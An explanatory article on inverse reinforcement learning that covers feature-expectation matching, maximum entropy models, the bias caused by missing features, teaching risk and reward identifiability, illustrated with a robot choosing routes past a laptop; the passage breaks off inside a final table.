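# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations when the true features are unknown

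## How rewards are learned when the features are known

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone values from how they act. The learning system, or learner, receives recordings of an expert, which can be a person or another system, and infers a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how much the expert values them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reviews later uses, including flying a remote-controlled helicopter, sailing a boat and predicting how pedestrians will move.

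The usual reason to learn a reward function, rather than just copy the expert's behaviour, is that a reward often still applies when the surroundings change. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a driver crossing a city. A learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies at a junction the driver never reached, where a copy of the driver's turns is useless.

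Most classic methods assume that the learner already has the right features, meaning the measurable aspects of the world that the reward depends on, such as the distance to a laptop. This assumption is still common. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume that the features are known, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts (an appendix relaxes this last condition).

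### States, rewards and features

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a robot carrying a cup across a room that contains a laptop, the state includes where the robot and the laptop are. An action is something the robot can do next, such as roll forward or turn. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced.

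The reward function R gives each state s a number R(s). A good policy collects a high total reward over time, which can mean passing through states with low rewards to reach better ones. Most methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a task never ends. The value of a policy is the discounted total it collects on average.

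Now the features. Write φ(s) for the list of feature measurements in state s, and w for the reward weights, one number per feature. The standard assumption is that

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

For the robot, φ₁ might be the metres it covers in a step and φ₂ the seconds it spends near the laptop. Weights of −1 and −4 would then charge it one point per metre and four points per second near the laptop. (Distance covered belongs to a movement more than to a state, but the mathematics is the same if the features describe state-action pairs.)

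A weighted sum of features can represent any reward if each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) both point this out. But the learner must then estimate a separate weight for every pair, and watching the expert steer around one laptop teaches it nothing about the next. With a short list of good features, each observation provides information about many situations. Assuming that such a list is available is therefore much more demanding than assuming that the reward is a weighted sum.

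Linearity has a useful consequence for the value of a policy π. Writing E for the average over everything that chance may do,

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they can be factored out of both the sum and the average. The remaining term, μ(π), is the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. For the robot, these are two numbers, its average distance and its average time near the laptop. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, even if they never take the same action.

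### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng built a learning method on that last fact. The learner cannot see the expert's weights w\*, but it can estimate the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging over demonstrations. Suppose it then finds a policy π whose own feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of μ_E. The gap in value between the two is

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

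where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second assumes that w\* has length at most 1, which only fixes the scale of the reward. For the robot's weights of −1 and −4, whose length is √17, the gap would be at most about 4.1ε. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without ever finding out what that standard is.

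To find such a policy, the method starts from an arbitrary one and repeats three steps. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then matches the expert closely enough.

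Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends, and that a number of demonstrations equal to

2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. Here k is the number of features, so this sufficient number grows slightly faster than in proportion to the list. Their experiments point the same way. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions, gave the learner one feature per region, and put rewards in only a few regions. The method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions, and it needed fewer still when the learner knew in advance which regions carried reward.

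They also used a driving simulator, in which one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learned weight on collisions was −0.0767 for a careful driver and +0.2340 for a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible. These signs make sense, but Abbeel and Ng guarantee only performance and make no claim about the weights, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

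### The maximum entropy model

Policies that take different routes can have the same feature expectations, so matching the expert's feature expectations does not determine which routes the robot takes. Suppose there are two short routes (4 metres) and two long ones (6 metres), and one route of each length spends two seconds near the laptop while the other avoids it. A robot that splits its trips evenly between the short route near the laptop and the long route that avoids it averages 5 metres and 1 second near the laptop. A robot that splits its trips evenly between the other two routes has the same averages. If the expert also averages 5 metres and 1 second, both robots match it perfectly, even though they have no routes in common.

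Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled such ties with a principle from statistics. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the features do not call for. In the four-route case it takes every route equally often. In general the answer has a simple form:

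P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z.

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the expert picks better options. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert almost always chooses the best trajectory. At β = 1, a trajectory with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues write the formula without β, so their weights already include it.

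This is a behaviour model, an assumed rule that links the expert's reward to the expert's actions. Economists independently developed a closely related model, the multinomial logit model of consumer choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two give the same choice probabilities. Economists, however, assume that the chooser always takes the best option, and that the choices look random only because the observer can't see everything the chooser weighs.

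Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is the amount of that feature in the expert's demonstrations minus the amount the model currently predicts. If the expert collects more of a feature than the model predicts, fitting increases that feature's weight. At the best fit, every difference is zero, so the model's feature expectations match the expert's and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again.

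Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a method that predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger version of the approach in Google Maps, a reward function with 360 million parameters that its developers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%.

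The formula for P(τ) comes with a condition, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: it is exact only where actions have predictable results. Suppose an expert can take a long safe path or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The obvious extension multiplies exp(R) by the probability of each chance outcome. A large enough reward at the end of the lucky shortcut then outweighs the small chance of getting there, and the formula describes an expert who gambles, as if luck were one of the available actions. The causal version of the model avoids this by working backwards from the end of the task, one decision at a time:

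Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),  π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Here s′ is the next state, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the average value of the possible next states. The value is averaged because the expert can choose actions but not their outcomes. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the two versions give the same probabilities.

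### Three routes past a laptop

Without the route that is both short and clear of the laptop, three routes remain, and the robot must trade off distance against time near the laptop. The expert's weights are −1 per metre and −4 per second near the laptop, with β = 1 and no discounting.

| Route | Length (metres) | Seconds near laptop | Reward | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4 − 8 = −12 | 0.247% |
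| B | 6 | 0 | −6 − 0 = −6 | 99.719% |
| C | 6 | 2 | −6 − 8 = −14 | 0.033% |

Route B scores 6 points higher than A and 8 higher than C, so the formula gives B a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 99.7%.

Now run the inference the other way. The learner knows the three routes, their features and β, and it sees how often the expert takes each route. It does not know the weights. Dividing one probability by another cancels Z, and taking the logarithm leaves a difference in reward:

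ln(P(A)/P(C)) = β(R(A) − R(C)) = w₁(4 − 6) + w₂(2 − 2) = −2w₁

ln(P(B)/P(C)) = β(R(B) − R(C)) = w₁(6 − 6) + w₂(0 − 2) = −2w₂

From the observed frequencies, the first log-ratio is 2 and the second is 8, so w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −4, which are the expert's weights. Each equation contains only one weight because A and C differ only in length, and B and C differ only in time near the laptop. Any three routes would work if their features gave two independent equations for the two weights.

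This result depends on knowing β. The log-ratios determine only the products βw₁ and βw₂, so an expert with weights of −0.5 and −2 and β = 2 would behave identically. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* makes the equivalent point about features, that shrinking them all by some factor changes nothing if β grows by the same factor. Without β, the learner can still recover the ratio of the weights, that a second near the laptop is as bad as four metres of walking, which is enough to choose the best route.

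It also needs a lot of data, because the estimates depend on the expert's rare mistakes. In 10,000 trips the expert would take B about 9,972 times, A about 25 times and C about 3 times. Those counts give estimates of −1.06 and −4.05, which are close to the true values, but one or two more trips by C would change them noticeably. In 1,000 trips there is a more than 70% chance that C never appears, which would leave both log-ratios undefined.

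Adjusting the weights gradually reaches the same answer less directly. With both weights starting at zero, the model takes each route a third of the time and averages 5.33 metres per trip and 1.33 seconds near the laptop. The expert averages 5.995 metres and 0.006 seconds. The first adjustment therefore correctly lowers the laptop weight, but it wrongly raises the length weight, as though the expert preferred longer routes. Once the laptop weight has fallen far enough, the model predicts fewer trips by A than the expert makes, and from then on the length weight falls towards −1.

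### Three ways a feature can be unknown

All of this assumes the learner was given the features "length" and "seconds near the laptop". Without the right features, the learner is no longer guaranteed to do as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by calling for methods that construct and select features automatically. "Unknown features" can refer to at least three different problems, and a solution to one may be useless for another.

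The relevant features may be among a long list of candidates. For example, a robot might log two hundred measurements, and the learner must find the two that the expert cares about. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidates as polynomials of the state variables and keep those that correlate with the probability of the expert's trajectories. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes a test that scores each candidate separately, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

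The features may also be functions of the learner's observations that nobody has named. The robot could in principle compute the distance to the laptop from its camera image, but that distance is not on any list of features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that much earlier work relied on hand-selected features, and replaces them with a neural network. Some features are hard to specify even for the people who act on them. Abbeel and Ng remark that drivers are perhaps really maximising their "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to write as a function of the positions of cars.

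Finally, the reward may depend on things the learner does not observe. Say the expert takes the long way around the laptop only when the cup is full, and the robot's camera cannot see into the cup. Rawat and Rust explain that economists build this situation into their models from the start. In these models, the observer sees only part of what the decision maker sees, so a perfectly consistent rule looks random. The robot would record an expert who avoids the laptop only some of the time. Neither a longer list of candidate features computed from the same images nor a larger network would help, because the images do not show how full the cup is.

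## What goes wrong when a feature is missing

Suppose the robot still measures the length of each of the three routes past the laptop but no longer records the time it spends near the laptop. The expert behaves as before, with weights of −1 per metre and −4 per second near the laptop. The learner fits the maximum entropy model to the expert's trips using length alone.

Routes B and C are both 6 metres long, so the model has to give them the same probability. With a single weight w per metre, the probability of the 4-metre route A is

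P(A) = exp(4w) / (exp(4w) + 2 exp(6w)) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(2w)).

The expert takes route A on 0.247% of trips. To match the expert's average length of 5.995 metres, the model must take route A equally often, which requires exp(2w) ≈ 202 and therefore w ≈ +2.65. The expert loses one point per metre, but the learner infers that the expert gains 2.65 points per metre and so prefers longer routes.

| Route | Length (metres) | Seconds near laptop (hidden) | True reward | Expert's share of trips | Learner's share of trips |
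|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −12 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 | 99.72% | 49.88% |
| C | 6 | 2 | −14 | 0.03% | 49.88% |

The learner matches the expert's average length exactly, but its expected true reward is about −10.0 per trip, compared with the expert's −6.0. This is because half its trips follow route C, the worst of the three. If the robot always took the best route under its inferred reward, instead of drawing routes from the model, B and C would tie, and it would score −14 on every trip if it broke the tie in favour of C.

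More trips would not help, because the estimate settles at +2.65 even with unlimited data. Forbidding positive weights, on the grounds that nobody likes walking further, would not help either. The best remaining fit would be a weight of zero, and the robot would then take each route a third of the time and average −10.7. Fixing the weight at its true value of −1 would be worse still, because the robot would then take route A on 79% of trips and average −11.6.

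The false weight on length therefore helps somewhat in this room, because the only short route passes the laptop and length is partly a proxy for keeping away from it. Econometricians call this effect omitted-variable bias. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes its work on missing observations as being in the same spirit.

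In another building the false weight could do great harm. Given a ten-metre corridor and a six-metre one, the model would favour the longer by about 40,000 to one, wherever the laptops were. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) considers a world with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the things a person values. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising that reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A robot that only matches the expert's features is more constrained, since its routes have to stay about as long as the expert's.

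### Directions the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose by matching an expert with the wrong features. They use the standard reward, R(s) = w\*·φ(s), with the weights w\* scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview (unrelated to route A). In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. It can also blend them, as a sensor does when its reading depends on several things. For the robot that measures only length, A = (1 0), and multiplying the pair (metres, seconds) by A leaves just the metres.

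The robot can still tell route B from route C and follow either one, but it has no measurement on which they differ. The kernel of A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. These are the changes in the true features that leave the learner's measurements unchanged. Going from route B to route C adds 0 metres and 2 seconds, and this change, (0, 2), is in the kernel of A = (1 0).

The teaching risk is the most that the reward can change per unit of movement in such a hidden direction:

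ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The risk equals the length of the part of w\* that lies inside the kernel, so it is between 0 and 1. For the routes, scaling the weights to length 1 gives w\* = (−1, −4)/√17. Only laptop time changes along the hidden direction, so the risk is 4/√17, or about 0.97. If the robot recorded laptop time but missed route length, the risk would be 1/√17, or about 0.24.

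The learner can have zero risk without having every feature. A single gauge that showed metres plus four times the seconds, A = (1 4), would be enough. It would not register some changes, such as four more metres and one second less near the laptop, but those changes don't affect the reward.

The teaching risk depends on the units. Measuring laptop time in milliseconds instead of seconds changes its weight to −0.004 and cuts the risk from 0.97 to 0.004, although the robot has no more information than before. The loss of reward stays the same because the hidden differences become a thousand times larger numerically. A teaching risk therefore means little without the size of the feature differences.

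Those differences enter as follows. Suppose the learner matches the expert perfectly on everything it measures. The difference between their feature expectations, μ_E − μ_L, then lies in the kernel, and the definition of the risk gives

|w\*·(μ_E − μ_L)| ≤ ρ ‖μ_E − μ_L‖.

For the routes, the two sides of this inequality are equal. The expert and the learner differ by 0 metres and 0.997 seconds per trip. Multiplying 0.997 by 0.97, and by √17 to return to the original scale, gives 3.99 points, which is the gap between −6.0 and −10.0.

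Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues extends this to a learner that matches only approximately. If the feature expectations agree to within ε in the learner's own measurements, then

|w\*·(μ_E − μ_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρD.

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to the kernel. The proof splits μ_E − μ_L into a hidden part, inside the kernel, and a visible part, perpendicular to it. A maps the visible part to a vector shorter than ε, so the visible part itself is shorter than ε/σ(A). Since w\* has length 1, the visible part changes the reward by at most ε/σ(A). The hidden part can be as long as D, and each unit of its length changes the reward by at most ρ, so it changes the reward by at most ρD.

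More demonstrations and better optimisation shrink ε but don't change ρD. The theorem guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as an optimal expert when the risk is small, but it guarantees little when the risk is large. For the three routes, D is √8, the distance between routes A and B. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 11.3 points even with perfect matching, which is more than the 8-point difference between the best and worst routes.

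Haug and colleagues also found the bound too pessimistic in their experiments, and they call it "overly conservative" in general. They divided a 20-by-20 grid into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random reward weights. For each number of measurements from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices, and each time the learner used a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to try to match an optimal expert. The learner's performance varied less as the risk fell, which is consistent with the theorem, but learners with a fairly high risk often did well too.

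Part of the reason must be that the bound covers the worst match the learner could find. High risks are also hard to avoid in a test like this, because if the weights point in a random direction, the average squared risk with ℓ measurements is 1 − ℓ/100. A learner with 50 of the 100 possible measurements therefore still has a risk of about 0.71.

High-risk learners also did better with less discounting (γ = 0.9) than with more (γ = 0.75 or 0.5). Haug and colleagues explain that a learner with little discounting can do well if it knows of one good place, however distant, while a learner with heavy discounting has to reach a good place quickly and so needs to know where the good places are.

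### Why an optimal expert can look mistaken

A missing feature also distorts how the learner judges the expert. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, meaning every weighted sum of its own measurements. (The one exception is trivial: if all the weights are zero, every policy is equally good.)

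The proof is geometric. Each possible policy's feature expectations define a point, and together these points fill a solid region. The expert's point is on the surface, as far as the region extends in the direction of w\*. If the risk is above zero, some hidden direction leads from the expert's point into the interior, and moving that way changes nothing the learner measures. From an interior point there is room to move in any direction, including the one that increases the learner's reward. Some policy therefore scores higher than the expert under the learner's reward, whatever that reward is.

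This argument depends on the region having a smooth surface, which Haug and colleagues assume. But *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that the region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, when there are finitely many states and actions, discounting, and some chance of starting in every state. At a corner, the hidden directions may run along an edge without entering the interior.

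The three routes are an example. Their region is a triangle with one route at each corner, and the side from B to C runs exactly in the hidden direction. Route B therefore looks optimal to the learner, tied with C, under any positive weight on length. The proposition fails here, but this hardly helps the learner, which can regard the expert as optimal only by assuming that the expert prefers longer walks. Under the true weight of −1 per metre, the expert seems to waste two metres on every trip.

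Theorem 2 limits how bad an optimal expert can look. For at least one choice of weights of length 1, the expert falls short of the best policy, as the learner scores it, by no more than

D ‖A‖ ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The limit goes to zero with the risk and grows without bound as the risk approaches 1. It is loose for the routes as well, allowing a shortfall of 11.3 where the weight of −1 gives a shortfall of 2.

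Medical records raise the same problem. Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL can conclude that treatment B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

They then hid features to measure the effect. In a simulated navigation task, a variable hidden from the learner determined whether the expert turned left or right at one point. Standard IRL predicted nearly all of the expert's actions elsewhere but only 67.9% of those near that point. In a cancer-treatment simulator, its accuracy was 93.7% when only the least informative feature was hidden and 87.9% when the time step was the only feature available.

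The third test used real intensive-care records, in which doctors chose no treatment, a drug to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. Accuracy was 63.2% with all the recorded variables and 54.8% with time alone. Adding a group of weakly predictive variables to time raised it only to 55.2%. As with the teaching risk, the number of missing features matters less than how relevant they are to the decision. These figures are harder to interpret than those from the simulators because nobody knows what a complete record would contain, and some of the unexplained decisions may reflect real inconsistency among doctors.

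### When the best demonstration is the worse lesson

If the learner is missing a feature, an expert who simply demonstrates optimal behaviour may teach it poorly. Haug and colleagues show this with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling). Each run starts in a random cell, and every step moves one cell left or right. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. That cell's reward is 0, so the feature is irrelevant, all of w\* lies in the kernel, and the teaching risk is 1.

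The optimal expert heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, averaging a reward of 0.75 per step once it gets there. The mirror-image policy heads left, alternates between cells 1 and 2, and averages −0.75. Across all starting cells, both policies pass through the middle equally often and equally soon. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations may therefore end up with either policy.

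If the expert instead goes to the middle cell and alternates between cells 3 and 4, it averages only 0.25. The mirror image of that policy alternates between cells 2 and 3 and averages −0.25. The new demonstration is worse than the previous one, but it raises the learner's worst outcome from −0.75 to −0.25. It visits the middle as often as the rules allow, so any policy that matches it must also keep returning to the middle and cannot settle at the bad end of the row.

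The advantage exists only in the worst case. If the learner were equally likely to end up with the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, its expected reward would be zero under either lesson. An expert who has reason to think the learner will guess right should still demonstrate the optimal policy.

The row of cells also shows that Proposition 1 can hold without a smooth surface. The optimal expert sometimes crosses the middle cell on its way right. It does so more often than necessary if the learner's weight on that cell is negative, and less often than possible if the weight is positive, so no nonzero weight makes the expert look optimal.

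Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, found a similar effect with a different cause. Their learner has all the reward features but also has its own preferences, such as avoiding certain coloured cells. They placed objects worth 1.0, 0.9 or 0.2 on a grid, with coloured cells near the more valuable ones. A learner that avoided the coloured cells on or beside the most valuable objects earned a reward of 0.01 after demonstrations of the optimal policy. The same learner earned 7.20 when the expert gave demonstrations that fit its preferences. A learner with no such preferences earned about 8.0 either way. These rewards are averages over ten random grids, so in this setting adapting the demonstrations to the learner helps in ordinary cases as well as the worst one.

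No learner can exactly copy an expert that acts differently in two situations that look identical to the learner. When the expert is itself a program, some recent methods account for this while training it. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the expert and the learner train together, and the expert is penalised for acting in ways the learner cannot predict from its more limited observations. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives the example of an expert that observes every neighbouring cell of a grid, while the learner observes only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to look around.

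They therefore train the expert to act on a representation that the learner can also compute from its own observations. In several simulated environments, this substantially reduced the gap between expert and learner while preserving task performance. However, these learners copy a policy rather than infer a reward, and the method requires the designer to control the expert's training, which isn't possible when the expert is a surgeon or a taxi driver.

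### Choosing which feature to teach

A better demonstration limits the damage, but the learner still can't observe the missing features. The alternative is to change A, which Haug and colleagues do by letting the expert add a row f to the matrix. This gives the learner the extra measurement f·φ(s). It could mean adding a sensor to a robot or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. If the expert could add any row, the best choice would be w\*, which amounts to telling the learner the reward. Haug and colleagues assume instead that the expert can only choose from a fixed list of teachable features, because sensors cost money and people can only use features they understand.

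Their method is greedy, in that it takes the best single step each time without planning ahead:

1. The expert works out, for each feature on the list, what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. The expert teaches the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. The learner trains a new policy to match the expert's demonstrations, using its enlarged set of measurements.
4. They repeat this until the learner performs nearly as well as the expert or the budget of features runs out.

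A robot that starts with no features has a risk of 1. Teaching it length would reduce the risk to 0.97, and teaching it time near the laptop would reduce it to 0.24, so the expert teaches time near the laptop first. Teaching it length next reduces the risk to zero.

Haug and colleagues first checked whether the method chooses sensible features to teach. They used a 10 by 10 grid with 25 features, a few highly rewarding blocks and a few heavily penalised obstacles, and started the learner with five random measurements. In most of 100 runs, the first feature taught marked a highly rewarding block or an obstacle.

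A further experiment, on larger grids and again over 100 runs, compared three ways of choosing which features to teach from a list of 70 random ones. Greedily picking the feature that most reduced the teaching risk worked significantly better than picking at random. Simulating a full round of learning for every remaining feature, then teaching the one that led to the best performance, did slightly better still. But this takes far more computation, and the expert has to know the learner's algorithm, whereas the greedy method needs only the kernel of A and the true weights. The simulation can also mislead, because two policies that look the same to the learner may earn very different true rewards, and the real learner may end up with a different one from the simulated learner.

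A conference reviewer of *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) pointed out that the teaching risk cannot be computed without the true reward weights, w\*, and that people usually turn to IRL because they do not know them. An expert who can write down the weights can use the risk to plan lessons, but neither a learner nor an engineer who has only the demonstrations can use it to find out how much the learner is missing.

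The expert must also know what the learner measures. Later work relaxes some assumptions about how the learner responds to a lesson. Tschiatschek and colleagues let the expert adjust its demonstrations after observing the learner's response, and this expert did nearly as well as one who knew the learner's preferences from the start. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) deals with an expert who knows neither the learner's policy nor how the learner updates it, and who sees only a little of its behaviour. But an expert who does not know which features the learner lacks still has no kernel from which to compute the risk, which is one reason why methods that let people teach features to robots take a different approach.

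Finally, the theory is linear, so it requires both the rewards and the learner's measurements to be weighted sums. Giving each state its own feature would let it represent any true reward, but A would then need a column for every state. A learner that builds its features with a neural network fits the theory less well, because its measurements change during training, so there is no fixed A whose kernel the expert could examine.

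## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the reward

Suppose that the learner, unlike the robot with the missing feature, can assign a separate reward to every action in every state, so no feature is missing. It has watched the expert long enough to know exactly how often the expert takes each action in each state. It also knows how the environment works and which behaviour model the expert follows, including β. A reward is identifiable if all this information determines it. Usually it doesn't, because an expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the learner cannot tell which from the choice alone.

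### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible. Their expert follows the causal version of the maximum entropy model, in which (with β = 1) π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

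The learner knows π, γ and the probability of each next state s′. It does not know V, the value that the expert places on being in each state. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues is that any guess will do. Pick any number v(s) for each state and define

r_v(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

An expert with the reward r_v has the value function v and follows exactly the policy π.

We can check this by substituting v for V in the equation that defines the value function, V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r_v(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]). The terms containing γ cancel, which leaves log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)). This equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1, so v solves the equation. It is the only solution because applying the right-hand side to two different candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, whereas the gap between two solutions would not change. The resulting policy is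 exp(r_v(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)) = π(a|s).

With five states and two actions, the reward consists of ten numbers. The policy gives only five independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves five numbers free, the values v(s). With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers and the policy gives only n(k − 1), so the learner is always short by one number per state.

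The simplest guess is v = 0 everywhere, which gives the reward log π(a|s). Under this reward, all states are equally valuable and the expert never needs to look ahead. A commuter who walks to the station every morning would do so because they enjoy walking in that direction, whether or not there is a train to catch. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this reward still gives the correct differences in value between policies in the environment where the learner observed the expert. Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of the terms v(s) − γv(s′) collapses to v(s₀), the value of v at the starting state, because every later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Switching from one candidate reward to another therefore changes the value of every policy by the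 same amount, so the differences between policies are identifiable even though the reward is not. This can fail in a new environment.

### Potential shaping

Replacing v with v + c adds c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward. This is potential shaping, which shifts value between earlier and later steps without changing the best behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. In the maximum entropy model, the expert's behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002.

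In the row of five cells, every step moves one cell left or right. Suppose γ = 0.9 and we add 10 points to the reward for every move out of cell 5 and subtract 9 for every move into it. An expert who enters cell 5 loses 9 points now and gains 10 one step later, which are worth 9 now. The changes cancel, so the expert behaves as before, but anyone reading the new reward would think the expert dislikes entering cell 5.

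*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. These include comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. The table gives some of the paper's results for unlimited data, ignoring steps that never occur.

| The learner observes | What stays undetermined |
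|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| A policy in which better actions are exponentially more likely | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | The scale, and in some environments more than that |

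(If rewards may also depend on the next state, then behaviour leaves a further freedom. Reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the action's average reward stays the same.)

An expert who never makes mistakes shows only which option is better. If an expert makes exponentially fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how much better the option is. The calculation of the weights for the three routes relied on this. The less accurate the assumed link between mistakes and stakes is, the less reliable this extra information is.

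Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data narrows down the reward whenever each kind rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

### What a second expert adds

Suppose a second expert has the same reward but a different discount factor, or acts in an environment where the same actions have different effects. Each expert's policy yields a formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

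log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

With five states and two actions, there are ten linear equations in ten unknowns, the entries of v₁ and v₂. These equations cannot determine the reward completely, because adding the same constant to every reward changes neither policy. At most nine of them are independent, and nine independent equations are enough to determine the reward up to that constant.

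Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different experts determine the reward in this way. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned that condition into one a computer can check directly. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix whose rank is the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this rank is 2n − 1.

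The row of five cells shows how much the details matter. In the turning row, an expert at either end steps back towards the middle whichever action it picks. In the walled row, an expert that moves into the wall at either end stays where it is.

| First expert | Second expert | Rank (9 needed) | Free numbers besides the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning row, γ = 0.9 | None | – | 4 |
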